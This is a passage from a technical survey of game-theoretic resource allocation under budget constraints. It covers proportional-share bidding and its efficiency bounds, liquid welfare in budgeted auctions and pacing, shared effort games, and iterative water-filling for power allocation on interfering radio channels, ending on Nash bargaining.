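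Most methods are designed to find a variational equilibrium, as Dreves and Kanzow (2009) observed. In potential games, this is because maximising the potential over a convex shared budget gives a variational equilibrium, as *Tutorials on Advanced Optimization Methods* shows. Any procedure in which players jointly increase the potential therefore tends to end at one. To find other equilibria, Nabetani, Tseng and Fukushima (2011), in *Parametrized variational inequality approaches to generalized Nash equilibrium problems with shared constraints*, solve a family of variational inequalities instead of a single one.

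Kulkarni's coupled example shows why one might want another equilibrium. Its potential is $0.01x_1 + 0.02x_2$, which leaves out the benefit player 2 gets from player 1's use. Maximising it gives player 2 the whole budget and an efficiency of 0.02, while letting player 1 choose first gives the optimum. Rosen's weights can also select the optimum. If player 1's weight is three times player 2's, the procedure maximises $0.03x_1 + 0.02x_2$ and player 1 gets the whole budget. However, choosing that weight requires knowing that player 1's use benefits player 2, which cannot be inferred from either player's own slope.

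## Fixed budgets divided among contested resources

Players can also compete by spending private budgets as bids on resources that several of them want. The best-studied rule for dividing such a resource gives each player a share equal to its share of the bids. If player $i$ bids $x_{ij}$ on resource $j$, it receives the fraction

$$r_{ij} = \frac{x_{ij}}{\sum_k x_{kj}}$$

and pays its bid. Kelly proposed this proportional rule in 1997 for the capacity of network links. Payoffs are coupled because every extra bid shrinks the other players' shares.

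The rule's efficiency depends on what players can do with the part of their budget they don't bid. A company that buys bandwidth can keep the leftover money, but a research group whose computing credits work on only one cluster has no other use for them, so it spends them all.

### Bidders who can keep their money

Take a single resource, and let player $i$'s payoff be $v_i(d_i) - b_i$, where $d_i$ is its share, $b_i$ is its bid and $v_i$ is a value with diminishing returns. The total of all bids, $B$, is the price of the whole resource. A player who takes this price as given bids until one more unit is worth exactly $B$ to it. Johari, Mannor and Tsitsiklis, in *Efficiency Loss in a Network Resource Allocation Game*, recount Kelly's result that such players reach the optimum. A player who realises that its own bid raises the price stops earlier, where

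$$v_i'(d_i)\,(1-d_i) = B .$$

The factor $1-d_i$ is close to 1 for a player with a tiny share of the resource and 1/2 for a player with half of it, so players with large shares hold back the most.

Suppose one large player values the whole resource at 1 and many small players each value it at $a < 1$. The small players bid until the total bid $B$ is almost $a$, and the large player stops bidding when its share $d$ satisfies $1 - d = a$. Total value is then $d + (1-d)a = d + (1-d)^2$, which is lowest at $d = 1/2$, where it equals 3/4. The optimum gives everything to the large player and is worth 1. Johari and Tsitsiklis proved in 2004 that no other values with diminishing returns yield a smaller fraction of the optimum, so the price of anarchy is exactly 3/4. If the owner can supply more of the resource at a rising cost, and welfare is total value minus that cost, Johari and colleagues put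 the guarantee at about 0.66 of the optimum.

A weaker guarantee, that efficiency is at least 1/2, has a short proof. Let $d_i^*$ be player $i$'s share at the optimum, and suppose the player bids $d_i^*$ times the total of the others' bids. Its share is then $d_i^*/(1+d_i^*)$, which is at least half of $d_i^*$, so with diminishing returns it gets at least half of $v_i(d_i^*)$. At equilibrium no player gains by switching to this bid. Summing over the players, payoffs total at least half the optimal value, minus the total bids $B$. Total value is payoffs plus $B$, so it is at least half the optimal value. *Welfare guarantees for proportional allocations* (Caragiannis and Voudouris, 2014) extended this argument to coarse correlated equilibria, which learning players can approach, and to players with independent private values.

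Private information can reduce efficiency much more when there are several resources. *On the Efficiency of the Proportional Allocation Mechanism for Divisible Resources* (Christodoulou, Sgouritsa and Tang, 2015) shows that efficiency can then be arbitrarily close to zero for concave values. It is at least 1/2 if a bundle is never worth more than the sum of its parts.

### Budgets with no other use

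*A Price-Anticipating Resource Allocation Mechanism for Distributed Shared Clusters* (Feldman, Lai and Zhang) studies $m$ players who bid for time on $n$ machines. Player $i$ must bid its whole budget $X_i$, and money doesn't appear in its payoff. The payoff is $\sum_j w_{ij} r_{ij}$, where $r_{ij}$ is the share of machine $j$ that the player receives and $w_{ij}$ is the value it puts on the whole machine.

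To find one player's best response, drop the index $i$ and let $y_j$ be the total that the others bid on machine $j$. The last unit of budget must earn the same on every machine that the player bids on, so

$$\frac{w_j\,y_j}{(x_j+y_j)^2} = \lambda ,$$

where $\lambda$ is the shadow price of its budget. Solving for $x_j$ and using the budget to eliminate $\lambda$ gives

$$x_j = \frac{\sqrt{w_j y_j}}{\sum_{k\in K}\sqrt{w_k y_k}}\Big(X + \sum_{k\in K} y_k\Big) - y_j ,$$

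where $K$ is the set of machines that receive a bid. To find $K$, the player ranks the machines by $w_j/y_j$ and includes as many as it can from the top before the formula gives a negative bid.

For example, suppose a player with a budget of 1 values two machines at 0.8 and 0.2, and the other players' bids total 0.5 on each. The formula gives bids of 0.83 and 0.17. If the values were 0.95 and 0.05, the formula would give a negative bid on the less valued machine, so the player would put the whole budget on the other. The calculation uses only the total bid on each machine, so players need not reveal their preferences or individual bids to one another.

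This game can lack an equilibrium. Suppose player 1 values only machine 1, while player 2 values both. Player 2 wins all of machine 2 with any positive bid, so it always gains by moving part of that bid to machine 1. But if it bids nothing on machine 2, it gets none of that machine. Feldman and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists if each machine has at least two players who value it.

They measure efficiency for players with equal budgets of 1, each of whom values all the machines together at 1. With two players, efficiency is always at least 3/4, the same bound as Johari and Tsitsiklis's but for a different reason. Suppose player 1 values the machines at 0.9 and 0.1, and player 2 values them at 0.1 and 0.9. In one equilibrium, each player bids 0.9 on its favourite and 0.1 on the other machine, and efficiency is 0.91. In another, player 1 bids 0.99 on machine 1 and 0.01 on machine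 2, while player 2 bids 0.54 on machine 1 and 0.46 on machine 2. Player 2's 0.46 already wins it about 98 per cent of machine 2, and the rest of its budget has no better use than a bid on machine 1, which it values little. Efficiency is then 0.83. In equilibria of this kind, efficiency approaches 3/4 as the value each player places on the other's favourite shrinks to zero.

### Specialists crowded out by generalists

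With more players, wasted bidding can destroy most of the value. Feldman and colleagues give an example with $n$ machines, $n$ specialists and $n^2$ generalists. Each specialist values a different machine at 1 and the others at 0. Each generalist values every machine at $1/n$. The optimum gives each machine to its specialist, for a total value of $n$.

At equilibrium, the specialists bid everything on their own machines and the generalists spread their budgets evenly. Each machine receives $n^2 \times 1/n = n$ from the generalists and 1 from its specialist. A specialist therefore gets $1/(n+1)$ of its machine, and the specialists' payoffs total $n/(n+1)$. The generalists hold the remaining $n/(n+1)$ of every machine, but value each machine at only $1/n$, so their payoffs over all $n$ machines also total $n/(n+1)$. Hence

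$$\text{efficiency} = \frac{2n/(n+1)}{n} = \frac{2}{n+1}.$$

| Machines | Players | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 110 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 10,100 | 0.02 |

Since $m = n^2 + n$, efficiency falls roughly as $2/\sqrt{m}$. Feldman and colleagues state that efficiency in games of this kind never falls below the order of $1/\sqrt{m}$.

The loss occurs because players have no other use for their budgets. If the same 110 players valued unspent money, and each of the ten machines were worth 1 to its specialist and 0.1 to each generalist, the condition $v_i'(d_i)(1-d_i)=B$ would give a total bid of about 0.1 on each machine. The specialist would get 90 per cent of the machine, and efficiency would be 0.91, because generalists stop bidding once the price of a machine approaches what it is worth to them.

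### Simulations and fairness

Feldman and colleagues also simulated 100 machines with between 5 and 250 users. In one set of runs, they drew each user's values for the machines from a uniform distribution. In the other, they gave each user and each machine a random profile of three resources, such as processor speed, memory and bandwidth, and matched the profiles to get the values. Each user started with bids proportional to its values and then repeatedly switched to its best response.

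Payoffs settled within about five rounds, with an efficiency of about 0.9 whatever the number of users. In the uniform runs, this was roughly 50 per cent better than leaving the bids in proportion to values, and in the matched runs it was 30 per cent better. Users who can measure their payoff but have no formula for it can use a cruder method, which moves a small fixed sum from the machine with the lowest marginal return to the one with the highest. With this method, total welfare stabilised within 100 rounds, but with fewer than 60 users the individual bids had not converged after 500.

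These results don't contradict the bad case, which requires 10,000 generalists with identical preferences to reach 0.02 on 100 machines. They suggest that ordinary variety in preferences prevents the collapse. They provide little evidence about clusters where a large majority of users have no particular preference and a few badly need one machine.

The equilibrium is also much fairer than the optimum, which can leave some users with nothing. Any user can guarantee itself $1/m$ of every machine by bidding on each one in proportion to the others' total bids there. In the bad case, the generalists get exactly this minimum. In the simulations, the worst-off user's payoff was more than 0.6 times the best-off user's. Feldman and colleagues also measured envy as the ratio of what a user's own share was worth to it to what any other user's share would have been worth to it. The lowest ratio was at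 least 0.97 in the simulations, and it is provably at least 0.83.

### Counting value only up to the budget

Those efficiency figures assume equal budgets. When budgets differ, the sum of values becomes a poor benchmark. In the earlier auction, a bidder who valued a good at 10 but had only 1 to spend lost to a bidder who valued it at 2. Efficiency was 0.2, but no rule based on payments could have identified the loser as the bidder who valued the good more. Azar, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Liquid Price of Anarchy*, observe that most advertising exchanges and online marketplaces would also sell to the bidder with a moderate value and a moderate budget.

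The usual replacement counts each player's value only up to its budget $c_i$:

$$LW(d) = \sum_i \min\{v_i(d_i),\, c_i\}.$$

Dobzinski and Paes Leme call it liquid welfare, and Syrgkanis and Tardos call it effective welfare. It is the most revenue that a seller who knew every value and budget could collect for the allocation $d$. In the example, the good adds 1 to liquid welfare if bidder 1 gets it and 2 if bidder 2 does, so the equilibrium has an efficiency of 1. Using liquid welfare changes only how efficiency is measured, and the players still maximise their full value minus what they pay.

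Azar and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that favouring participants with substantial investments keeps an economy healthy. That argument is reasonable for an advertising exchange but much harder to accept for water or hospital beds, because the measure counts a poor person's need only up to what that person can pay.

When outcomes are random, the result also depends on whether the cap applies before or after averaging. Suppose a bidder with a budget of 1 has a one-in-ten chance of winning a good that it values at 10. Its expected value is 1, so capping after averaging gives 1, while capping each outcome first gives only 0.1. Azar and colleagues use the stricter method of capping each outcome first. For separate first-price auctions, they prove an efficiency of exactly 1/2 at pure equilibria. If bidders randomise, the guarantee is only about 0.02, and it requires additive values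 and goods that divide into at least as many shares as there are bidders.

### The proportional rule with budgets

Caragiannis and Voudouris and most later authors cap each bidder's value at its budget after averaging. For one resource divided by the proportional rule, the 2014 paper proves that equilibrium liquid welfare is at least 0.36 of the optimum and gives an example in which the ratio approaches 1/2. Bidder 1 values the whole resource at 1 and has a budget of 0.083. Bidder 2 values it at 0.1 and has no budget limit. At equilibrium, bidder 1 bids its whole budget, bidder 2 bids 0.008, and bidder 1 gets 91 per cent of the resource. But bidder 1's value is capped at 0.083, which it would reach with only 8.3 per cent of the resource. Giving the rest to bidder 2 would raise liquid welfare from 0.092 to 0.174, so the equilibrium has an efficiency of 0.53. Measured by the sum of values,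 its efficiency is 0.92.

Christodoulou and colleagues raised the guarantee to 0.38. Caragiannis and Voudouris (2017), in *The efficiency of resource allocation mechanisms for budget-constrained users*, then closed the gap for pure equilibria by describing the worst case exactly. All the bidders but one spend budgets that total $C$, and they count for $C$ whatever share they have. The remaining bidder has no budget limit and values the whole resource at $\lambda$. If it bids $s$, its equilibrium condition gives $\lambda = (s+C)^2/C$. Efficiency is the liquid welfare at equilibrium divided by what it would be if this bidder had everything:

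$$\frac{C + \lambda\, s/(s+C)}{C+\lambda} = \frac{C^2 + sC + s^2}{2C^2 + 2sC + s^2}.$$

This is never below 1/2 and approaches 1/2 as $s$ shrinks to zero. The exact price of anarchy is therefore 1/2.

Without budgets, other rules guarantee higher efficiency than the proportional rule. Sanghavi and Hajek designed a rule in which players still pay their bids and efficiency is at least 7/8 with two players. Maheswaran and Basar, among others, reached an efficiency of 1 by changing the payments. Caragiannis and Voudouris proved that when players have budgets, no rule for $N$ players can guarantee an efficiency above $1/(2 - 1/N)$, which is 0.67 for two players and approaches 1/2 as $N$ grows.

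Their proof uses two games that have the same equilibrium under any such rule. In the first, $N$ players without budgets all value a share $x$ at $x$, so every split, including the equilibrium shares $d_i$, gives the optimal welfare of 1. In the second, the player with the smallest share is unchanged, but every other player has a budget of $d_i$ and values a share $x$ at $d_i + x$. Adding a constant to a player's value doesn't affect its incentives, and nobody was paying more than $d_i$, so the equilibrium stays the same and liquid welfare is still 1. But the players with budgets now contribute $d_i$ to liquid welfare even if they get nothing, so giving the whole resource to the unchanged player raises it to $2 - d_{\min}$, which is at least $2 - 1/N$.

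The proof hardly depends on assigning a value to getting nothing, because a value that rises steeply from zero to $d_i$ over a tiny share gives almost the same result.

Sanghavi and Hajek's rule does worse than the proportional one once players have budgets. Suppose a rival has bid its whole budget $C$. Under the proportional rule, another player bids nothing if it values the whole resource at less than $C$. Under Sanghavi and Hajek's rule for two players, a small bid buys only half as much, so the other player bids nothing unless it values the whole resource at more than $2C$. The loss can then be $2C$ out of a possible $3C$, and the guarantee drops to 1/3.

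| Rule | Guarantee without budgets, sum of values | Guarantee with budgets, liquid welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Sanghavi and Hajek | 0.875 (two players) | 0.33 |
| Maheswaran and Basar | 1 | At most 0.67 for two players |
| Caragiannis and Voudouris, two players pay their bids | Not given | 0.56 |
| Caragiannis and Voudouris, two players, other payments | Not given | 0.65 |

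### Auctions for whole goods

Under the proportional rule, a player can afford any bid within its budget. In an auction where the highest bidder wins the whole good, what a bidder pays can depend on which goods it wins and on the others' bids. Kroll, Schäfer and Tsikiridis (2026), in *Tight Liquid Welfare Guarantees for Auctions with Budgets*, point out that this makes the auction a generalised game, because the others' bids determine which bids a player can afford.

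A smoothness proof may require a player to switch to a bid it cannot afford. In that case, Kroll and colleagues have the player use the bid only part of the time and otherwise stay out. A bidder with a value of 10 and a budget of 1 would use it one time in ten. If the bid costs at most 10 on average, the bidder's expected payment is at most 1. The bidder also keeps a tenth of the guarantee, which is all that a cap of 1 requires.

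The budget therefore holds only on average, and a bidder can overspend on a particular occasion. This describes an advertising campaign that runs through thousands of auctions reasonably well, but not a bidder with a fixed amount of cash at a single sale.

Their guarantees cover coarse correlated equilibria. In the table, values are "subadditive" if a bundle is never worth more than the sum of its parts. "Fractionally subadditive" values are a narrower class that includes all values with diminishing returns.

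| Auction | Bidders' values | Guaranteed efficiency | Exact? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate goods, winner pays own bid | Fractionally subadditive | 0.457 | Yes |
| Separate goods, winner pays own bid | Subadditive | 0.333 | Open, at most 0.457 |
| Separate goods, winner pays own bid, one multiplier for all bids | Additive | 0.457 | Yes |
| Separate goods, winner pays second-highest bid* | Any that never fall as goods are added | 0.5 | Yes |
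| Separate goods, everyone pays their bids | Subadditive | 0.333 | Yes |
| Identical units, winners pay own bids | Diminishing returns | 0.457 | Yes |
| Identical units, winners pay highest losing bid* | Diminishing returns | 0.457 | Yes |
| Advertising slots, winners pay own bids | Fixed value per click | 0.457 | Yes |
| Advertising slots, winners pay next bid down* | Fixed value per click | 0.387 | Yes |

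The asterisks mark guarantees that also require bidders not to overbid. On average, the most a bidder's bids could cost it for what it wins must not exceed the value counted for those winnings. Without this assumption, the second-price auction would not be at the top of the table. Suppose bidder 1 values a good at 1 and bids nothing, while bidder 2 values it at 0.01 and bids 1. Bidder 2 wins and pays nothing. Bidder 1 would have to pay 1 to win the good, so this is an equilibrium, and its efficiency is 0.01.

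The effect of budgets on the guarantee depends on the auction format. Budgets don't change the guarantee for second-price auctions or for identical units sold at the highest losing bid. They lower it from 0.433 to 0.387 for advertising slots sold at the next bid down, and from 0.632 to 0.457 for separate first-price auctions.

### One multiplier for every auction

An advertiser who enters millions of auctions a day cannot work out a separate bid for each. The standard shortcut is pacing, in which the advertiser multiplies all its values by a single number between 0 and 1 and bids the results. Filos-Ratsikas, Kokkalis and Latifian (2026), in *Nash Equilibria in Auctions with Pacing Strategies*, treat this multiplier as the player's action in simultaneous first-price auctions without budgets. They prove that the price of anarchy and the price of stability over all such games with an equilibrium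 are both $1 - 1/e$, or about 0.632, so a designer who could always choose the best equilibrium would have no better guarantee.

The loss arises because the bidder must use the same multiplier for both goods. For example, a large bidder might value two goods at 1 each, while nobody else wants the first and two rivals each value the second at slightly more than 0.5. If the large bidder sets its multiplier at zero, it gets the first good free and has a payoff of 1. To win the second good as well, it must bid slightly more than 0.5 on both, which reduces its payoff to slightly less than 1. It therefore lets a rival have the second good, and efficiency is about 0.75. If it could bid separately on each good, it would bid nothing on the first and outbid the rivals on the second, and the allocation would be optimal.

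Adding contested goods increases the loss when rivals' values are chosen so that the large bidder barely prefers to give up all of them. With 10 uncontested goods and 17 contested ones, efficiency is about 0.64.

To prove that it never falls below 0.632, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues let a bidder switch to a random multiplier $T$ with density $1/(1-t)$ between 0 and $1-1/e$. Consider a good that the bidder values at $v$ and that currently sells for $p$. If $p/v$ is within that range, the bidder's expected gain from the good is

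$$v\int_{p/v}^{1-1/e} (1-t)\,\frac{1}{1-t}\,dt = \Big(1-\frac1e\Big)v - p .$$

If $p/v$ is higher, the gain is zero and the right-hand side is negative. Adding these gains over the goods each bidder would win at the optimum shows that payoffs total at least $(1-1/e)$ times the optimal welfare, minus the seller's revenue. Since welfare is payoffs plus revenue, it is at least $(1-1/e)$ times the optimal welfare.

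The step that adds up the gains good by good fails when bidders have budgets, because a bidder may be able to afford a given multiplier on any one good but not on all the goods it would win at that multiplier. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues expect even a bound on efficiency to need new techniques. Kroll and colleagues proved a bound in the same month, the 0.457 in their table, by letting players stay out part of the time and measuring liquid welfare. Some equilibria in which players randomise are that inefficient.

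Equilibrium is a weaker prediction here than in the proportional game, because a pure equilibrium may not exist. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues give an example in which one bidder values two goods at 0.5 and 1, and the other values them at 0.5 and 0.3. At every pair of multipliers, one of the bidders gains by raising its multiplier to win another good or by lowering it to pay less. Deciding whether a game has a pure equilibrium is NP-complete, and the general problem with budgets is at least as hard because it includes games in which no budget binds.

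### Budgets spent on joint projects

In all these contests, bids only decide who gets an existing resource. In shared effort games, players put their budgets into projects whose value grows with their contributions. *When Effort May Fail* (Polevoy, Trajanovski and de Weerdt, 2023) studies games in which each project's value is proportional to the total effort it receives. The players who contribute at least a fraction $\theta$ of the largest contribution to a project split its value equally, and the others get nothing.

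In their example, two authors have 5 and 20 hours to divide between two papers, and $\theta$ is 0.2. One paper earns 4 per hour of work and the other 2. If both authors put all their time into the better paper, it is worth 100 and each gets 50. This is the optimum, and it is also an equilibrium because moving an hour to the other paper earns at most 2 there and reduces the author's credit from the better paper by at least 2.

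The threshold can make an equilibrium inefficient. Suppose the second author has 30 hours instead of 20. If that author puts at least 29 hours into the better paper, the first author's 5 hours are too few to earn any credit there, so the first author works on the lesser paper. The second author then gains by moving one hour to the lesser paper, which is just enough for an equal share of its credit. The papers are now worth 116 and 12, for a total of 128, and neither author can gain by changing how they divide their hours. If both had worked only on the better paper, the total would have been 140, so efficiency is 0.91.

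An earlier bound for shared effort games assumed that each player receives at least a fixed fraction of its marginal contribution, a weaker form of the condition in valid utility games. Polevoy and colleagues note that a positive threshold violates this assumption, because a player who contributes just under the threshold adds value but receives nothing. For two players, they determine exactly when a pure equilibrium exists and find the prices of anarchy and stability. For more players, they prove partial results and use simulation to search for equilibria.

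## Private power budgets on interfering channels

In the bidding games, a rival's bid takes away part of a resource, whereas radio transmitters affect one another through interference, which reduces the data each unit of power can carry. Each transmitter must divide its private power budget among several frequency bands, and the best division depends on how the others divide theirs.

### Additively coupled games

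Su and van der Schaar treat this problem as one member of a family, the additively coupled sum constrained games. Player $n$ divides a private budget $M_n$ among $K$ uses and gets

$$u_n(a) = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[h_n^k\big(a_n^k + f_n^k(a_{-n})\big) - g_n^k(a_{-n})\Big],$$

where $h_n^k$ always rises but has diminishing returns. The others' actions enter in two places. Through $f_n^k$ they move the player along its own curve, which changes what its next unit of spending earns. Through $g_n^k$ they add or remove an amount that the player cannot influence, so this term affects welfare but not the player's choice.

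For transmitters, the uses are frequency bands and the payoff is a data rate. Let $H_{mn}^k$ be the gain from transmitter $m$ to receiver $n$ in band $k$, and let $\sigma_n^k$ be the background noise. If receivers treat interference as extra noise, user $n$ can achieve

$$r_n = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\log_2\left(1+\frac{H_{nn}^k a_n^k}{\sigma_n^k+\sum_{m\ne n}H_{mn}^k a_m^k}\right).$$

Each logarithm is the log of the total received power minus the log of the noise and interference power, which gives $h$ and $g$. The remaining function is $f_n^k = \sum_{m\neq n} F_{mn}^k a_m^k$, where the coupling $F_{mn}^k = H_{mn}^k/H_{nn}^k$ is the interfering gain divided by the user's own gain.

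The family also includes networks of servers in which each node divides its traffic among several classes to keep its own queueing delay low. All these games meet the standard conditions for an equilibrium to exist.

### Water-filling

A transmitter's best response has a simple form. It picks a level $w_n$ and tops up each band to that level:

$$a_n^k = \max\left(0,\; w_n - \frac{\sigma_n^k+\sum_{m\ne n}H_{mn}^k a_m^k}{H_{nn}^k}\right),$$

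with $w_n$ set so that the powers add up to the budget. Engineers call this water-filling, because the power settles like water poured over an uneven floor. A user with a budget of 3 that faces noise levels of 1, 2 and 6 fills to a level of 3. It puts 2 in the first band, 1 in the second and nothing in the third. The water level is inversely proportional to the shadow price of power.

Water-filling needs only the total noise and interference in each band, which the user's own receiver can measure. Yu, Ginis and Cioffi therefore proposed in 2002 that the users of neighbouring telephone lines water-fill repeatedly, each treating the others' latest powers as noise. If this process converges, the result is a Nash equilibrium, as *Convergence of Iterative Water-Filling in Multi-User Non-Cooperative Power Control* (2025) restates.

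Simultaneous water-filling need not converge. *Game theory and the frequency selective interference channel* (Leshem and Zehavi, 2009) gives an example with three users, two bands and all gains equal to 1. Each user has a power of 1, and the noise is 1 in the first band and 2 in the second. If all three users water-fill at once, they all choose band 1, then all move to band 2 because of the interference, and then all move back. Each user's rate averages 0.37. In one equilibrium, two users occupy band 1, the third occupies band 2, and each gets 0.58. In this example, the users reach an equilibrium if they take turns. Starting from silence, the first user puts all its power in band 1, the other two each split their power evenly between the bands, and no user can then gain by changing its allocation.

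Taking turns also fails in the second example. Each of three users receives interference from only one other, in a circle, with a gain of 2. Budgets and noise are as before. A user whose interferer puts $q$ in band 1 responds by putting $2-2q$ there, limited to between 0 and 1. In the only equilibrium, every user puts 2/3 in band 1. But if one user puts 0.7 there, the next chooses 0.6, the next 0.8 and the next 0.4, and soon every user is switching its whole budget back and forth between the bands.

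### When best responses converge

Every response in the circle doubles the previous error because the cross gain is 2. If the cross gain were below 1, the errors would shrink. In general, Su and van der Schaar build a coupling matrix whose entry for users $m$ and $n$ is the largest $|F_{mn}^k|$ across all bands, with zeros on the diagonal. Its spectral radius, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues, measures how fast errors can grow as they pass from user to user. The spectral radius equals the cross gain in the circle, and for two users it is the square root of the product of their couplings.

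A spectral radius below 1/2 guarantees that there is exactly one equilibrium and that best responses converge to it from any starting point, whether players move in turn or simultaneously. If all couplings have the same sign, a spectral radius below 1 is enough. In both cases the error shrinks by at least a constant factor per round.

The fixed budget explains the difference between 1/2 and 1. Suppose one player moves one unit of spending from use 2 to use 1. If both couplings equal $F > 0$, use 1 becomes less attractive to another player and use 2 more attractive, so the other player moves at most $F$ units. If the couplings are $F$ in use 1 and $-F$ in use 2, both uses become less attractive, and the other player may move $F$ units out of each into a third use, for a total of $2F$. Interference always has the same sign, so transmitters need only the weaker condition. For logarithmic payoffs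 such as data rates, a different proof gives the limit of 1 whatever the signs.

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The first example has a spectral radius of 2, yet the users settled when they took turns. The conditions still improve on earlier results for $N$ users, which required every coupling to be below $1/(N-1)$. In the circle of three, the earlier results would require a cross gain below 1/2 instead of 1.

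In *Asynchronous Iterative Waterfilling for Gaussian Frequency-Selective Interference Channels*, Scutari, Palomar and Barbarossa (2008) show that a spectral radius below 1 also means users don't have to update on a fixed schedule. Some may update more often than others, and they may use outdated measurements, provided that nobody stops updating and old measurements are eventually discarded. The matrix can leave out bands that a user would never choose. In a simulated network of seven cells, the condition held more often as receivers moved closer to their own base stations, where interference is relatively weaker.

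Convergence can disappear suddenly as coupling grows. Su and van der Schaar simulated five servers with three classes of traffic. Their conditions for convergence almost always held when half of the served packets went on to another server, but almost never when the share was 58 per cent.

For transmitters, the coupling matrix contains only gains, so the size of the budgets has no effect on these guarantees. It can matter when $f$ is not linear. Su and van der Schaar's example has two players and two uses, with $h(x) = -e^{-x}$ and

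$$f_n^1 = \sqrt{(b^1)^2+1}-\sqrt{(b^2)^2+1}, \qquad f_n^2 = -f_n^1,$$

where $b^1$ and $b^2$ are the other player's actions. The best response is $a_n^1 = M_n/2 - f_n^1$, within the limits of the budget. If the other player has a budget of $M$ and moves slightly away from an even split, this player moves the opposite way by $2M/\sqrt{M^2+4}$ times as much. With budgets of 2/3 and 1, a disturbance that has passed through both players is 0.57 times its original size. With budgets of 2 and 1, it is 1.26 times as large. In the simulations, best responses settled with the smaller budgets and often failed to settle with the larger ones.

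### The gap for two users and two bands

Take two users and two identical bands, with a direct gain of 1, a cross gain of 0.5, noise of 1 and a power budget of $P$ each. The spectral radius is 0.5, so there is one equilibrium, and by symmetry both users spread their power evenly. Each gets

$$2\log_2\left(1+\frac{P/2}{1+P/4}\right).$$

If each user instead takes one band for itself, there is no interference and each gets $\log_2(1+P)$.

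No other use of the two budgets gives a higher total. If the users put $x$ and $y$ into the same band, then

$$\left(1+\frac{x}{1+y/2}\right)\left(1+\frac{y}{1+x/2}\right)\le 1+x+y ,$$

because after multiplying out the denominators, the right-hand side is larger by $xy(x+y)/4$. The rates in a band therefore add up to at most the logarithm of 1 plus the total power in it. The two bands share a total power of $2P$, and since the logarithm has diminishing returns, the sum is highest when each band has $P$. Separate bands are the cooperative optimum.

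| Power budget | Rate each at equilibrium | Rate each with separate bands | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 2.56 | 3.46 | 0.74 |
| 100 | 3.10 | 6.66 | 0.46 |
| 1,000 | 3.16 | 9.97 | 0.32 |

Larger budgets widen the gap between the equilibrium and the cooperative optimum. At equilibrium, extra power raises both the signal and the interference, so a user's signal in each band never exceeds twice the combined noise and interference. Each user's rate therefore stays below $2\log_2 3$, or about 3.17, while the rate with separate bands has no upper limit. The price of anarchy and the price of stability are equal, and both fall towards zero as $P$ grows.

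At the even split, an extra unit of power does the other user the same harm in either band, so ignoring marginal externalities does not explain this loss. If users charged each other for interference at prices based on this harm, they would still have no reason to change the split. The gain appears only with larger moves. At $P = 100$, a user that shifts 5 units from one band to the other loses 0.006, and the other user gains 0.012.

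The gap also appears when each user fixes a target rate and spends as little power as possible. *Distributed Power Allocation with Rate Constraints in Gaussian Parallel Interference Channels* (2008) proposes this version because the equilibria of the rate game can be unfair, giving high rates to the users with the best channels. This version is a generalised game because the power a user needs depends on the others' power. In the two-band example, a target rate of 3 requires a power of 42.6 per user at equilibrium but 7 with separate bands. For targets of 3.17 or more there is no equilibrium, because each user's increase in power forces the other to increase theirs again.

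### Weak and strong interference

Separate bands are not always better. For a cross gain of $h$ in place of 0.5, even spreading gives both users more exactly when

$$P < \frac{1-2h}{h^2} .$$

With $h = 0.1$, this holds for budgets up to 80. Interference is then so weak that users lose more by giving up half of the bands than they gain by avoiding interference. For any positive cross gain, a large enough budget makes separation better.

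Leshem and Zehavi describe three cases, which Laufer and Leshem had identified in 2005. Suppose that each user follows one of two policies, keeping to its own band or water-filling against whatever the other does. For $P = 100$, the rates work out as follows:

| Cross gain | Both keep to their bands | Both water-fill | Water-filler facing a user who keeps to its band | User who keeps to its band facing a water-filler |
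|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6.66 | 7.87 | 8.90 | 4.94 |
| 0.3 | 6.66 | 4.09 | 7.13 | 3.28 |
| 0.7 | 6.66 | 2.51 | 6.70 | 3.28 |

With a cross gain of 0.05, water-filling is the better policy whatever the other user does, and both users are better off when both follow it. At 0.3 it is still better for each user, but both would gain if both kept to their own bands, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. *Game theoretic aspects of distributed spectral coordination with application to DSL networks*, by Laufer, Leshem and Messer, shows that water-filling on telephone lines can have the same problem. Leshem and Zehavi report that the procedure converges in all typical cases on such lines, so users can consistently end up with a poor outcome.

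At 0.7 the policies form a game of Chicken, in which a user facing a water-filler does better to keep to its own band, because the water-filler then moves most of its power to the other band. This doesn't create a second equilibrium in the choice of powers, because an equilibrium is defined with the other user's powers held fixed.

The equilibria change once the cross gain reaches 1. If user 2 puts its whole budget in band 2, that band is so noisy for user 1 that it prefers to stay in band 1. The reverse also holds, so separate bands become an equilibrium as well as the optimum. At $P = 100$, the price of stability jumps from 0.30 to 1. In the separate-band equilibrium, each user puts its whole budget into one use, which is the exception that Dubey's theorem allows. Even spreading is still an equilibrium, but it is unstable above a cross gain of 1. If one user deviates slightly, alternating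 best responses lead to separate bands. *Power Allocation Games on Interference Channels with Complete and Partial Information* (2015) describes an algorithm for channels with several equilibria that finds the one with the lowest weighted interference.

All these figures assume that receivers treat interference as noise. If the cross gain is at least $1+P$, a receiver could instead decode the interfering signal and subtract it. Both users could then transmit in both bands as though the other were absent. Leshem and Zehavi cite this result, due to Carleial, but consider such decoding practical only for a small number of interfering users.

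### The Nash bargaining solution

With identical users, separate bands are an obvious agreement. If the users differ, they also have to settle how much of the spectrum each one gets. Nash's bargaining theory of 1950 gives an answer based on two things: the set of payoffs that the players can achieve by agreement, and the disagreement point $d$, which lists what they get if they fail to agree. The Nash bargaining solution is the outcome that maximises

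$$\prod_{n=1}^{N}\big(u_n - d_n\big)$$

among those in which nobody gets less than $d_n$.

Nash showed that, when the set of achievable payoffs is convex, closed and bounded, the Nash bargaining solution is the only one that meets four requirements. It must be Pareto optimal, and it must treat players in identical positions identically. The chosen outcome must not change when a player's payoff is given a different unit or zero point, or when outcomes the players would not have chosen are removed. Leshem and Zehavi caution that these requirements may not suit every situation, and other theorists have proposed alternatives.

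Leshem and Zehavi (2007), in *Cooperative game theory and the Gaussian interference channel*, use the Nash equilibrium as the disagreement point, on the grounds that no user would accept less than it can get by competing. In their basic model, the channel is the same at all frequencies. At the equilibrium everyone spreads power evenly, and an agreement gives user $n$ a fraction $\rho_n$ of the band for itself. The user concentrates its power there and gets a rate proportional to

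$$\rho_n\log_2\left(1+\frac{S_n}{\rho_n}\right),$$

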